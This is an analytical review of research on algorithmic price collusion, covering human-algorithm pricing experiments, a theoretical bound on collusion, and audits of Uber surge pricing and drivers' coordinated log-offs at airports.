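Calvano and colleagues' programs competed only with each other, but real sellers often face a mixture of people and software. Economists have studied such mixed markets in experiments where volunteers play sellers for real money. In most of these experiments, all sellers offer the same product, customers buy from whoever is cheapest, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share the customers. A game usually ends after a random number of rounds, so participants have a reason to care about later rounds. They then play further games, usually against new rivals, so researchers can see whether experience changes how participants play. Participants cannot talk to each other, so any collusion is tacit.

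### One algorithm among three sellers

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, put 309 participants into markets with three sellers, each of whom charged either 100 or 60. Each seller earned 800 per round if all three charged 100, and 480 if all three charged 60. If one seller charged 60 while the others charged 100, that seller earned 1,440 and the other two earned nothing.

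In about half of the markets, an algorithm set one seller's price, and a participant who made no decisions received that seller's profit. The algorithm played a version of tit-for-tat. It charged 100 in the first round. In later rounds, it charged 100 with certainty if both rivals had charged 100 in the previous round, with probability one half if only one had, and never if neither had.

Some participants knew whether an algorithm was present, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance of one. In the third game, uninformed sellers chose the high price 51% of the time in markets with an algorithm and 22% of the time in markets without one. Among informed sellers, the figures were 38% and 28%, and the effect of the algorithm was not statistically significant. These shares include the algorithm's own choices, but excluding them does not change the ranking of the four groups.

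The algorithm's owner earned less than the human rivals in every game, probably because the algorithm was more likely than people to charge a high price after a rival had charged a low one. When one rival had charged 100 and the other 60, the algorithm charged 100 half the time, while people did so only 26% of the time. A seller charging 100 sells nothing if anyone charges 60. Each firm would therefore prefer a competitor to adopt such software first.

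Participants were poor at detecting the algorithm. Uninformed participants put the chance that one had been present at 58% on average in all-human markets, and at 46% when they had faced one. Those in all-human markets seem to have blamed software for other people's failure to cooperate.

### Two sellers or three

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, varied the number of sellers and the number of algorithms in an experiment with 313 participants. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5. The 60 customers would pay up to 4, and the competitive price was 1. The algorithm was a Q-learning program that had trained against similar programs and no longer learned.

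In training, the algorithm had learned a rule that game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift. It charged 4 if all sellers had charged 4, or all had charged 1, in the previous round. Otherwise it almost always charged 1. After a price cut, the algorithm therefore charged 1 for at least one round, and it went back to 4 only after all sellers had charged 1 in the same round.

The table shows average market prices, meaning the lowest price on offer. The figures for markets without people come from simulations.

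| Algorithms in the market | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| Three | – | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm did not significantly change the price, but replacing both brought it close to the monopoly level. With three sellers, replacing one person seems to have lowered the price, the opposite of what Normann and Sternberg found. The evidence for this is fairly weak because each of the two conditions had only seven independent groups.

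The two algorithms' rules probably explain much of the disagreement. When one person raised the price, the tit-for-tat program followed half the time, while the win-stay, lose-shift program did not respond. With the second program, restoring the high price required both people to charge 1 in the same round as the algorithm and then both charge 4 in the next. Most pairs never did this, and their prices stayed near 1. Normann and Sternberg's participants also had only two prices to choose from, which makes coordination easier.

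The number of sellers changes how much a person can gain by exploiting the algorithm. Someone who has worked out the algorithm's rule can charge 3 when it charges 4, then 1 when it charges 1, and repeat. Against one algorithm, this cycle earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105 per round, which is less than the 120 from always charging 4. Against two algorithms, it earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100, which is more than the 80 from always charging 4. Yet Werner estimates that about 29% of people used the cycle in each kind of market. Many people facing one algorithm therefore earned less than they would have by always charging 4, and most people facing two algorithms did not use the cycle even though it was more profitable.

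Experience also affected prices. In markets with three human sellers, the average price rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, which did not differ significantly from the 2.26 that three algorithms reached. If the experiment had stopped after one game, the algorithms would have looked much more collusive than people.

### Recommendations that sellers can ignore

Some pricing software only recommends prices, as RealPage's does for landlords. Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, tested whether recommendations alone can coordinate competitors. They assigned 162 participants to markets of three sellers, who chose prices from 1 to 10. One group received no recommendations. In the other two groups, an algorithm recommended a single price to all three sellers in each round, and they were free to ignore it.

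The researchers took one algorithm from economic theory. It recommended a price of 10 until a seller charged something else, then 1 for three rounds, then 10 again. No seller could gain by deviating if the others followed the recommendations. The researchers made the other algorithm gentler because people in earlier experiments had rarely punished each other so harshly. After a round in which prices differed, it recommended the lowest of those prices. Once all three sellers charged the same price, it recommended 10 again.

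The gentle algorithm lowered the median price across groups to 2.77, compared with 4.42 without advice. If one seller cut the price from 10 to 6, the algorithm recommended 6 to everyone, and a seller could then gain again by charging 5. In many markets, prices fell to 1. The algorithm then recommended 10 because all the prices matched, but a seller who was alone in following this advice would have sold nothing.

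The theory-based algorithm left the average price about the same but made prices vary more between groups. Group averages ranged from 1.45 to 7.96, compared with 2.62 to 4.94 without advice. Prices tended to be lower than without advice in groups whose sellers had said in a questionnaire that they were unwilling to punish unfair treatment. This explanation for the wider variation is tentative, because there were only six groups per condition and the researchers looked for it after finding the main result.

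Recommendations in real markets may be more effective than those in the experiment. Hunold and Werner point out that their algorithms gave sellers no information about demand, so participants had less reason to follow the recommendations than a landlord has to follow RealPage's.

### Choosing whether to use the algorithm

In all these experiments the researchers decided who had an algorithm, but *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* let participants choose whether to use one. The 300 participants, in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, played five games in two-seller markets with the same customers, prices and algorithm as Werner's.

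A third of the sellers always priced by hand. Another third could let the algorithm set all their prices, a choice they made at the start of each game. The rest could adopt it as an adviser and override it in any round. Everyone practised against the algorithm first, and those who could adopt it also saw what sellers had earned in Werner's experiment when neither seller, one seller or both used it.

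Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and the condition. Adoption averaged 53% when participants had to give up control to the algorithm and 82% when they could override it. Adoption fell over time in both cases. The table shows average market prices.

| Condition | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing by hand only | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 |
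| Advice available | 2.09 | 2.22 |

People without access to the algorithm learned to collude, and by the fifth game their prices were the highest. The option to delegate raised prices at first and lowered them later, but made no significant difference over all rounds of all five games. The evidence that a collusive algorithm can make a market more competitive is therefore stronger when the algorithm only gives advice, which kept prices low from the start.

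When both sellers delegated, the price was 4 in every round. After the first game, however, both did so in only about a quarter of the markets where delegation was possible, while about half of the markets had one algorithm and one person. The next table shows sellers' average profit per round in that condition.

| Seller | Rival delegates | Rival prices by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 120 | 57 |
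| Prices by hand | 95 | 50 |

On these averages, a seller earns more by delegating, whatever the rival does. But individual results varied widely. In the first game, 59% of sellers who delegated and faced a person earned less than the average in markets between two people. Many had also seen the rival earn far more than they did, which may have discouraged them from delegating again.

They earned so little mainly because of the cycle described above, in which a person charges 3 and then 1. People used it in 44 of 127 mixed markets. An algorithm's owner facing a perfect cycle earns nothing in one round and 30 in the next. In practice, owners facing the cycle averaged 21 per round, compared with 90 in mixed markets without it. Only about 27% of the people who faced an algorithm cooperated with it consistently.

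When two human sellers could each delegate to an algorithm but neither did, they also earned less, about 50 each per round compared with 80 to 90 among people who never had the option. Those who refused the algorithm may have been more competitive to begin with. Many also opened a game by testing whether the rival was an algorithm, which may look like ordinary undercutting to a human rival.

Prices fell for a different reason when the algorithm only gave advice. Both sellers adopted it in 62% to 72% of markets. If they had followed its advice, the price would have stayed at 4, but it averaged about 2.5. Some sellers undercut when the algorithm recommended 4. It then recommended 1 as punishment, and returned to 4 only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round. Sellers charged more than 1 in 32% to 43% of the cases where it recommended 1. This prolonged the punishment, although some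 may have been trying to bring the price back up. The punishment should have lasted about one round, but it averaged 1.9 rounds overall and 3.1 in markets where only one seller had the algorithm.

### Did people give up profit to win?

A person who follows the cycle earns 105 per round instead of 120, but the rival earns 15 instead of 120. The researchers conclude that many participants were willing to earn less to beat their opponent. Their main evidence is that participants kept undercutting even after they had practised against the algorithm and seen the earnings figures.

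The cycle is unprofitable even with the random ending. Undercutting once gains 60 immediately and costs 90 in the next round, which has a 95% chance of happening, so the expected net loss is 25.5.

Still, the researchers inferred this motive from prices, and error could produce the same pattern. They cite an experiment by Duffy and colleagues in which people played a prisoner's dilemma against a program whose strategy they knew. Most participants defected more often than was good for them, even though no other person could lose from it. A wish to beat somebody cannot explain that, so mistakes probably account for some of the undercutting here too. A more direct test would compare how often people use the cycle when the algorithm's profit goes to another participant and when it goes to nobody.

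### Rules that run by themselves

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, published in September 2026, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues had 966 participants build pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial repricers. Participants could not set prices by hand. Each rule set a starting price, a response to winning the last sale, a response to losing it, and what to do when the price hit the upper or lower limit.

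Two rules then competed for 50 periods, taking turns to change their prices. There was one customer per period, and prices could range from 2 to 10. Each of the 483 pairs played five games together and could revise their rules only between games. The researchers tested six versions of the dashboard.

| Help on the dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| Chatbot | 3.52 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 |
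| Warning and chatbot | 4.15 |
| Warning and three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| Warning and one recommended rule | 5.28 |

The chatbot alone had no significant effect, but every version with a warning raised prices. In the most effective version, the dashboard showed sellers a message that both would earn more if both started at 10 and played tit-for-tat, along with a button that filled in the rule. About 40% of the rules in that group were of the tit-for-tat type, compared with 8% among people without help.

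Much of the effect came from higher starting prices. The differences between the dashboards were no longer significant after controlling for these prices. Ready-made rules also changed the kind of strategy people chose. When the menu included a resetting rule like those some Amazon sellers use, 30% of the chosen rules were of this kind, though people rarely built one themselves.

Some of the increase depended on both sellers having the same dashboard. Hillenbrand and colleagues ran the rules from the first game against rules that people had built without help. In this test, the recommended-rule version of the dashboard raised the price by only 0.63, compared with 1.85 when both sellers had it, although the 1.85 covers all five games.

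Sellers may have found it easier to keep prices high because they could not lose patience and override a rule halfway through a game. Keeping the same partner for all five games may also have helped. The experiment shows that some dashboards lead to higher prices than others, but it cannot show whether rules lead to higher prices than manual pricing, because nobody priced by hand.

The researchers also had language models design rules under the same conditions. Rules from Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than rules people designed without help. Two open models from early 2026, GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5, did better, especially when they reasoned at length before answering. In a small set of markets where both designers were reasoning models, the price averaged 5.20, about as high as people reached with the recommended rule.

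### A theory of human defection

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study how much one person can disrupt collusion among pricing algorithms. In their model, all N sellers use software, the software's strategies form a Nash equilibrium, and one seller then goes back to pricing by hand. They assume that this person follows a no-regret strategy, which over many rounds earns almost as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices that rivals actually charged.

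The main result follows from a short argument. Let 1 be the most that customers will pay, and suppose the sellers share the collusive profit equally, so that each earns c = 1/N per round. In equilibrium, nobody can earn more than c by switching strategies. A person could always charge some fixed price p and would make the sale whenever every rival charged more than p. The rivals can therefore all charge more than p in at most a fraction c/p of the rounds. With ten sellers, for example, they can all charge more than 0.5 in at most 20% of rounds. Adding up these limits over all values of p gives

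highest possible average price = c + c × ln(1/c) = (1 + ln N) / N

This limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. If profits are unequal, a similar limit applies as long as the person who defects had earned no more than the median seller. When two or more people price by hand, the limit is M/e^(M−1), where M is the number of those people, whatever strategies the other sellers use. That is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

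These numbers are upper limits on the price, and actual prices could be much lower. The limits have two important exceptions. The price can stay close to 1 if the seller who defects had been earning more than the others, or if the software recognises which seller is human and adapts to that person. In the second case, this is because the software no longer has to carry out threats meant to deter defection.

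The assumption about human behaviour fits the people who used the cycle surprisingly well. Against an algorithm that alternates between 4 and 1, the best fixed price is 3, which earns an average of 90 per round. The cycle earns 105, so by this standard these people had nothing to regret. But the standard doesn't account for how the algorithm responds to their prices. If they had not undercut it, it would have charged 4 every time and they would have earned 120.

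Werner's prices fit the theory less well. The theory implies that collusion is more fragile in larger markets, but replacing one algorithm with a person lowered the price from 3.97 to 2.61 with two sellers and did not lower it with three. The comparison is imperfect because people faced one selected algorithm, while the all-algorithm averages come from 1,000 separate training runs. Collina and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Schauer and Schnurr, which found that prices in mixed markets can fall below those in all-human markets because sellers struggle to coordinate.

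### Setting prices and withholding supply

Participants in these experiments set prices, directly or through software. Drivers decide whether to withhold supply, and none of the experiments tests that decision.

The nearest comparison is Werner's market with two people and one algorithm. The algorithm followed a fixed rule, and the two people could have exploited it through a cycle of both charging 3 and then both charging 1, much as drivers time their log-offs to exploit a surge rule. Most pairs failed to coordinate on this cycle or any other way of keeping prices up, whereas people who faced only algorithms often found the cycle within three games. Coordinating without talking may therefore be harder than learning how the software responds. These participants had no equivalent of the shouted signal that drivers used at Reagan National.

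A direct test would have participants choose whether to be online or offline instead of choosing a price. Ten participants could face the surge rule from the car-park example, with a short delay before the fare falls again, and earn money only from the trips they complete. Researchers could vary whether participants can talk, whether they can see who is still online, and how long the delay lasts. If log-offs collapsed whenever participants could not talk, that would suggest that log-offs by real drivers depend on explicit coordination.

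## What recorded fares show about induced shortages

Coordinated log-offs may leave traces in real-world fares, and two teams have collected enough of Uber's prices to look for them. The first, in 2015, learned a lot about how surge pricing worked but could not tell a driver who logged off from one who picked up a passenger. The second, in 2019, found evening surges at Reagan National that arriving flights did not explain, and similar price movements on six other routes. The evidence that drivers induced some of the surges is fairly good for Reagan National, mainly because drivers there said they did, but weak for the other six routes.

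### The 2015 audit

In 2015 the Uber app contacted the company's server every five seconds and received the surge multiplier, the estimated wait and the positions of the eight nearest cars. For *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) wrote a program that imitated the app, then ran 43 copies, each reporting a different location. The copies covered midtown Manhattan for two weeks in April and then downtown San Francisco for two weeks.

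The researchers measured supply by counting the cars that the copies detected, and demand by counting the cars that disappeared, leaving out those that might have driven out of the area. To check the method, they replayed New York taxi trips from 2013 through a simulated version of the app. The copies captured 97% of the taxis and 95% of the disappearances.

That check shows that the copies recorded nearly every car, but it does not show why cars disappeared. A car disappears from the app when its driver accepts a passenger and also when its driver logs off, so a coordinated log-off would have looked like a sudden burst of bookings. Uber also gave each car a new random identifier each time it came back online, so returning drivers would have looked like new ones. Chen and colleagues knew from a driver's blog that drivers discussed creating shortages. They detected no collusion but acknowledged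 that they might have missed it because they could not follow drivers over time.

The audit revealed more about the algorithm. Uber divided each city into areas, gave each area its own multiplier, and updated the multipliers every five minutes. The multiplier rose when the gap between available cars and bookings shrank, and it followed conditions in the previous five minutes most closely. About 40% of surges lasted five minutes and 20% lasted ten. From April 2015, some customers received an out-of-date multiplier for 20 to 30 seconds at a time. After the researchers reported this, Uber's engineers traced it to a bug.

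The five-minute interval between fare updates supports the two-driver game's assumption that drivers can return and take a passenger before the fare falls. Drivers who returned just after an update would have had almost five minutes at the higher price. Uber has changed its pricing since then, so the interval may be different now.

Surges attracted few extra drivers. Chen and colleagues compared periods when one area's multiplier was at least 0.2 above its neighbours' with periods when all areas had the same multiplier. In the surging area, the share of cars that had just come online was only 3.7% higher on average, and in five of the six areas they studied, more cars than usual drove away. Fewer cars disappeared, which the researchers interpreted as fewer bookings. They suggest that riders had learned to wait a few minutes for the price to drop. If drivers respond as weakly at airports,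 those who induce a surge would face little competition from newcomers. However, the audit covered only two city centres.

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict the next multiplier from the current one, the waiting time, and the difference between supply and demand. Their models explained 37% to 57% of the variation. In slides about the study, they attributed the limited fit to a lack of data about people who wanted a ride but did not get one. It is therefore not unusual for outsiders to see a surge they cannot explain, even when they have a rough count of the cars.

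Another early project, *Mining open datasets for transparency in taxi transport in metropolitan environments*, recorded prices on 800 routes once an hour for a week in April 2015. Hourly recording is too infrequent to follow surges that usually end within ten minutes.

### Fares from 59 urban areas

Schröder and colleagues recorded fares far more often and in many more places. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019 they collected about 28 million fare estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Of these routes, 63 began at airports, 23 at convention centres, 12 at train stations and 39 elsewhere in cities. At the time, Uber let outside programs request price estimates through an interface, and the researchers requested one for each route every 2 to 30 seconds, for three to seven days per location.

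Each reply gave a lower and an upper estimate of the fare, with the expected distance and duration of the trip. The researchers used the lower estimate for Uber's standard service. The data are quotes, not completed trips, and do not include the number of drivers online.

To isolate the surge fee, the researchers calculated the normal price from Uber's published rates. They had no record of tolls and airport fees, so they assumed that these were constant and that each route had been free of surge at least once. Under these assumptions, the smallest amount left on each route after subtracting the normal price from the fare was the tolls and fees.

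For the earlier five-mile, 15-minute trip in Washington, the published rates give $11.71 without the airport fee. If the lowest recorded quote were $16, the researchers would treat the $4.29 difference as fees, so a later quote of $26 for the same trip would include a surge fee of $10. On a route that surged throughout the recording, this method would count part of the surge as a fixed fee.

### Evening surges at Reagan National

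On Tuesday 4 June 2019, the route from Reagan National to Washington's Union Station had two long surges, from about 07:30 to 09:00 and from 16:00 to 19:30. Heavy traffic is an ordinary explanation for both. Trips take longer, so each driver completes fewer of them and fewer drivers are free.

Between about 19:00 and 03:00, a new surge in the fee came every 30 to 40 minutes. Each surge lasted around 20 minutes and peaked at about $10. Traffic was light by then, so Schröder and colleagues checked whether arriving passengers could be causing the surges.

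They had no data on ride requests, so they used the number of seats on landing aircraft instead. They took landing times and aircraft types from flight-tracking websites and assumed that the same share of seats on every plane led to an Uber request. They averaged the seats and the surge fee over five minutes and calculated the correlation between the two at different delays. A correlation of 1 would mean that the surge fee rose and fell exactly in line with arrivals, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

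The correlation between arrivals and the surge fee peaked at 0.31 between 20:00 and 02:00, with surges following arrivals by five minutes. Arrivals therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the fee. On other evenings the correlation reached 0.39, or about 15% of the variation. Average taxi departures from the airport in 2017 were fairly steady through the day, although somewhat higher in the evening from Thursday to Sunday.

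Uber Black, the company's premium service, hardly surged on the same route that day. If a rush of passengers had caused the surges, one might expect Black to have surged too. This is weak evidence, though, because few people pay for Black, and a crowd looking for cheap rides might not affect its price.

Schröder and colleagues concluded that changes in the number of available drivers must have caused at least part of the pattern. The conclusion is reasonable, because drivers had described log-offs at this airport, at this time of day, in a television report only weeks earlier. But that report came out before the recording began, and nobody noted when drivers switched off on the evenings in the data. In the supplement to an earlier draft, the researchers concede that "we do not know which, if any" of the peaks drivers had induced.

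Some details fit the drivers' account less well. If drivers timed their log-offs to landings, as they said, induced surges should follow arrivals fairly closely, so a weak correlation counts slightly against their account. However, a plane landed about every two minutes, so drivers who logged off five minutes before one landing were also logging off shortly before several others. The 20-minute surges are another reason to doubt that drivers stayed offline for only a minute or two, unless the fare took a long time to come down.

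The published version attributes the similar height of the peaks to a limit that Uber had placed on the surge fee after the reports, so the similarity is not evidence of coordination either. The draft treats it as part of the characteristic pattern.

### Sorting the routes

Schröder and colleagues then looked for similar price movements elsewhere. They first tried to identify individual surges and compare their number, height and length. The routes varied gradually on all three measures, with no clear divide between those that resembled Reagan National and those that did not.

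Their second method uses every change in the fare. They divided the fare by the base cost, to make trips of different lengths and in different currencies comparable, and calculated how much this ratio changed from one minute to the next. If the base cost is $16 and a surge raises the fare from $16 to $17.60 in a minute, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.1. If heavier traffic raises both the base cost and the fare to $17.60, the ratio stays at 1.

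They described the changes on each route as a mixture of three parts:

distribution of changes = w₀ × (no change) + w₁ × (narrow bell curve) + w₂ × (wide bell curve)

The weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Both bell curves are centred on zero, and each has a standard deviation, σ, that measures the typical size of its changes. The narrow curve represents rounding errors and slow movements in the base cost, and the wide curve represents surges. A computer finds the weights and standard deviations that make the recorded changes most probable.

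On a set of example routes, σ was about 0.003 for the narrow curve and 0.05 for the wide one. For a $16 trip, that means typical changes of about 5 cents and 80 cents a minute. The researchers plotted each route by the weight of the wide curve (w₂) and its standard deviation, which roughly measure how often the fare moved fast and by how much.

| Fast changes | Examples | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
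| Very small | Johannesburg, Brussels, London Heathrow | Little or no surge pricing |
| Large but infrequent | San Francisco airport, most city trips in Manhattan | Occasional strong surges |
| Large and frequent | Reagan National, Warsaw, Chennai | Repeated strong surges |

In the published paper, Schröder and colleagues liken six routes in the last group to Reagan National. These routes started at the airports in Warsaw and Chennai, at train stations in Montreal, Chicago and New York, and at another location in New York. The researchers point to repeated evening surges in Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, and afternoon and evening surges in New York, but do not single out a time of day for Chennai.

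The boundaries between the groups are a matter of judgement, because the routes did not form separate clusters on this chart either. The method also ignores the order of the changes, so shuffling a route's minute-by-minute changes would not move it on the chart. The researchers therefore had to look for the regular rhythm that made the evenings at Reagan National suspicious afterwards, by examining the fares over time.

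This caused errors in both directions. In the draft, Los Angeles airport and Lisbon fell into the same group as Reagan National, but their fares did not show the strong, frequent surges seen on the other routes. San Francisco airport fell into the group with infrequent surges, although the researchers describe its fares on the evening of 4 June as showing short, repeated surges like those at Reagan National. The method is useful for quickly choosing routes to examine more closely, but it does not reliably identify the pattern.

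### What a match can prove

Schröder and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that their findings "do not directly imply that all price surges at these locations are induced artificially". But they argue that the similarity to Reagan National and the incentives that exist wherever there is surge pricing support that explanation. They add that confirming it may require observing the supply of drivers directly. In the earlier draft, they went further and called induced surges a "likely conclusion".

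The more cautious wording is better, but the paper still describes these locations as likely to have induced shortages, which seems too strong. The researchers had one place where drivers were known to log off but no comparison place where surges were frequent and drivers were known not to log off, so they could not estimate how often ordinary surges produce a match. If ordinary surges did so on just 5% of routes, about seven of the other 136 would match without any log-offs, which is more than the six the paper highlights.

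Drivers' incentive to induce shortages is weaker evidence that they do so than it seems, because drivers in Brussels and Johannesburg have the same incentive if surge pricing operates there, yet fares in those cities hardly surged. The 160-driver simulation adds little evidence either, because its 20-minute limit on staying offline determined how long surges lasted. With a limit above 30 minutes, the simulated surges merged into a permanently high fare.

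Four of the six matching routes also could not be checked against demand, because the number of seats on landing aircraft does not measure passengers at train stations. All 12 train stations in the study had large, fast fare changes. Schröder and colleagues suggest that this is because a train can carry more people than a plane, and its passengers all reach the street at about the same time. This could explain the matches at three stations even if no drivers logged off.

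Even at airports, the number of seats on arriving planes is a rough guide to demand for rides. Some planes land half empty, some passengers connect to another flight, and those with luggage request a ride much later than those without. A correlation can also miss a real effect of arrivals if surge pricing starts only once requests exceed a threshold, because one landing may then have no effect while two close together cause a surge.

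The correlation with arrivals was weak at San Francisco, Warsaw and Chennai, and even at Brussels, which had almost no surges. This measure therefore normally produces a weak correlation, so the one at Reagan National is less remarkable than it first appears.

Surge pricing could also produce repeated peaks without anyone planning them. Chen and colleagues suspected that some riders wait when the fare jumps. If these riders all request a ride once it falls, they could start the next surge. Drivers could cause a similar cycle. If many leave the airport with passengers at about the same time, few remain and the fare rises until they return. The 30-minute round trip assumed in the simulation is close to the 30 to 40 minutes between the recorded surges.

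Nobody has tested whether this happens at Reagan National. The 2015 audit shows that short surges were common in two city centres, and Chen and colleagues thought Uber's prices were so volatile that they recommended smoothing them. Some of the fast changes on short trips may come from rounding rather than surges. Uber rounded its estimates to whole numbers, so a $10 fare could jump by 10% when the underlying price had moved by only a few cents. Smoothing the data reduces this problem.

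The six routes are therefore best treated as places to investigate, for example by visiting the pick-up area in Warsaw or asking drivers in Chicago what they do in the evening. It is impossible to tell from fares alone whether a price rose because drivers logged off or because a full train arrived.

### Newer data from drivers

Later studies have obtained records from drivers, which contain details that fare quotes lack. Binns and colleagues used data protection law to obtain Uber's records on UK drivers from 2016 to 2024. These records distinguish time carrying passengers from time online waiting for a request, and could in principle show several drivers at one airport going offline together.

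The study examined pay and did not look for log-offs. Its 258 drivers are also too few to detect them, because a log-off at one car park may involve more than a hundred people in one evening. A study of log-offs would need most of the drivers who wait at one airport to share their records. Drivers who had joined log-offs would have good reason to refuse, because Uber has threatened to close their accounts.

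*FairFare* (2025) describes a tool for collecting ride data in the United States. The tool gathered records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between January 2017 and November 2024, to support a campaign for legislation. Passengers paid $24.71 a ride on average, and drivers received $13.60 plus $2.82 in tips. Ride records show what drivers earned, but not which drivers were waiting with the app off. According to the paper, Uber does not disclose when or where it changes its pricing model, so a sudden change in fares may result from a new pricing rule rather than from anything drivers did.

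Published studies that use a platform's own records to look for log-offs are hard to find. Uber could check its June 2019 fares against its record of which drivers were online, but it does not appear to have published this comparison.

### Whether outsiders can still collect fares

Outsiders probably cannot repeat the 2019 recording without Uber's cooperation. Any registered program could once request fare estimates using an access key called a server token, but Uber tells developers that it no longer supports these tokens and cannot grant new ones. Uber's *Migration* guide still lists the price-estimate service, but using it requires a specific permission.

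A related service estimated the price of an individual ride. According to Uber's *POST /requests/estimate* page, developers could try the service with their own accounts but needed approval for wider use, and it would be deprecated on 10 December 2022. In an undated forum thread, *Uber Public APIs no longer available*, hobby programmers report that Uber removed them from its developer programme and withdrew their access.

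Researchers could still read prices off the app by hand, or imitate the app as Chen and colleagues did. But Chen and colleagues could not publish their data under Uber's terms of service, and they offer only portions of it to researchers at well-known institutions. Schröder and colleagues published summary statistics for all 137 routes and offer the full recordings on request, so others can at least test new explanations on the 2019 fares.

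New recordings would also be harder to interpret. The 2019 method works only if the normal fare follows published rates per mile and per minute. Binns and colleagues explain that under the pricing Uber introduced in London in 2023, fares also depend on factors the company does not disclose. Where Uber prices trips this way, researchers cannot calculate the normal fare, so they cannot tell how much of a fare is surge.

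## Telling coordinated withdrawal from ordinary market behaviour

Uber can see how many people asked for a ride and when each driver logged off, which outside researchers could not. Even with these records, a rise in fares alongside a fall in available drivers has at least seven possible explanations, most of them innocent. The hardest to tell apart are drivers who each decide to wait for a better fare and drivers who have agreed to wait together. Monitors of electricity markets face a similar problem when a power station stands idle while prices are high. They know much more about sellers' costs than Uber does, but economists still disagree about the best-known case, California in 2000.

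### Ordinary reasons to withdraw

Sellers sometimes withdraw when a platform sets their prices, without planning to raise them. Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan (2021), in *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, studied a marketplace where owners rent out their vehicles. The platform randomly divided owners into three groups. One group kept setting its own prices, another handed all pricing to the platform's algorithm, and a third could raise or lower the algorithm's prices by up to 30%.

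Owners who lost control of their prices made their vehicles available 18.9% less, cancelled 19.8% more bookings and left the platform at a 30.5% higher rate than owners who kept full control. Yet their revenue was 53.2% higher. The algorithm had lowered prices to get the vehicles rented more, so revenue fell by 26.2% per rented hour and by 36.1% per mile, and owners had more wear, cleaning and messages for each dollar they earned. Filippas and colleagues could not observe these costs directly, but such costs would explain why owners who could adjust the price reacted much less.

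A boycott is unlikely, although the availability figures alone might suggest one. Owners were randomly assigned to groups, so organisers would have had to recruit mainly owners who happened to land in one group. The withdrawal also differed in kind from an airport log-off, which lasts minutes and ends when the fare has risen.

Surge pay gives drivers their own reasons to log on and off. South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* describes a study in Guangzhou and Shenzhen which found that dynamic pricing helped part-timers, who picked the best times and worked more, but discouraged full-timers and hurt their earnings. Some full-timers may therefore go home on a busy evening shortly before part-timers open the app. On a chart of available drivers, this would look like a withdrawal followed by a return, even though different drivers left and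 arrived. It is unclear how strong this effect usually is, since Chen and colleagues found in 2015 that surges attracted few extra drivers.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what a platform should see under each explanation. The predictions follow from how each mechanism works, and nobody seems to have tested them side by side.

| Explanation | Ride requests | How drivers become unavailable | When they return | On a rival app |
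|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand spike | Jump | They accept trips | After the trip | Probably busy too |
| End of shifts | Normal | They log off around their usual hours | Next shift | Offline |
| Traffic | Normal | Their trips take longer | After the trip | Delayed too |
| Multi-homing | Normal | They accept trips elsewhere | After the rival's trip | Carrying a passenger |
| Lock-out | Normal | The platform logs them off | When the lock-out ends | Possibly online |
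| Independent waiting | Normal | They log off on a shared cue, such as a landing | When the fare reaches each driver's own target | Online or offline |
| Coordinated withdrawal | Normal | They log off within seconds of a signal | Together, once the fare has risen | Offline, if the group wants to stop riders from switching |

A platform can rule out several of these from its own records. During a demand spike or a traffic jam, drivers are carrying passengers rather than offline. Drivers who log off at the end of a shift do not come back 20 minutes later. The platform can easily identify lock-outs, but an outsider could easily mistake them for coordinated withdrawal. If many drivers at one airport refused the same low fares, a ten-minute lock-out like the one Uber used in the UK could remove them together and let them back together, perhaps at a higher fare.

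Synchronised log-offs are useful evidence of coordination, but a shared cue can also produce them. If 150 drivers each logged off at a random minute within an hour, two or three would do so in a typical minute, and 40 in the same minute would be practically impossible by chance. However, drivers who follow the same flight tracker may all log off when a plane lands, without any agreement.

The way drivers return may reveal more. Drivers who wait independently presumably have different targets, so some would return at $8 and others at $15, while a group that has agreed on $13 should return at $13. But independent drivers who all like round numbers would also return together at $10, and a group with many members who break the agreement would return a few at a time.

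An experiment could distinguish coordinated withdrawal from independent waiting better than either pattern. The platform could hide the surge fee from randomly chosen drivers at one airport for a few evenings. Drivers who wait independently for a particular fare would lose their cue, while those who follow a shouted instruction would log off and return as before. Drivers might defeat the experiment by checking the fee on a colleague's phone, but that would show that they share information.

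### Who holds the evidence

In February 2024 Lyft guaranteed drivers in some markets at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after external fees, and began showing them the split for each trip. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses Lyft's records of about 47 million rides, along with figures on how often people opened the app, requested a ride and went through with it. App openings include people who saw the fare and gave up, whom Chen and colleagues could not count.

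Li and colleagues estimate that the change increased drivers' weekly hours on Lyft by between 8.6% and 33.3%. Some of those hours may have come from rival platforms, so the researchers are developing a model that predicts from a driver's movements whether the driver also works elsewhere. Such predictions may be accurate enough for averages over thousands of drivers, but they are a poor basis for accusing an individual. To establish that a driver who logged off Uber at 20:05 was withholding and not carrying a Lyft passenger, an investigator would need Lyft's log for that driver.

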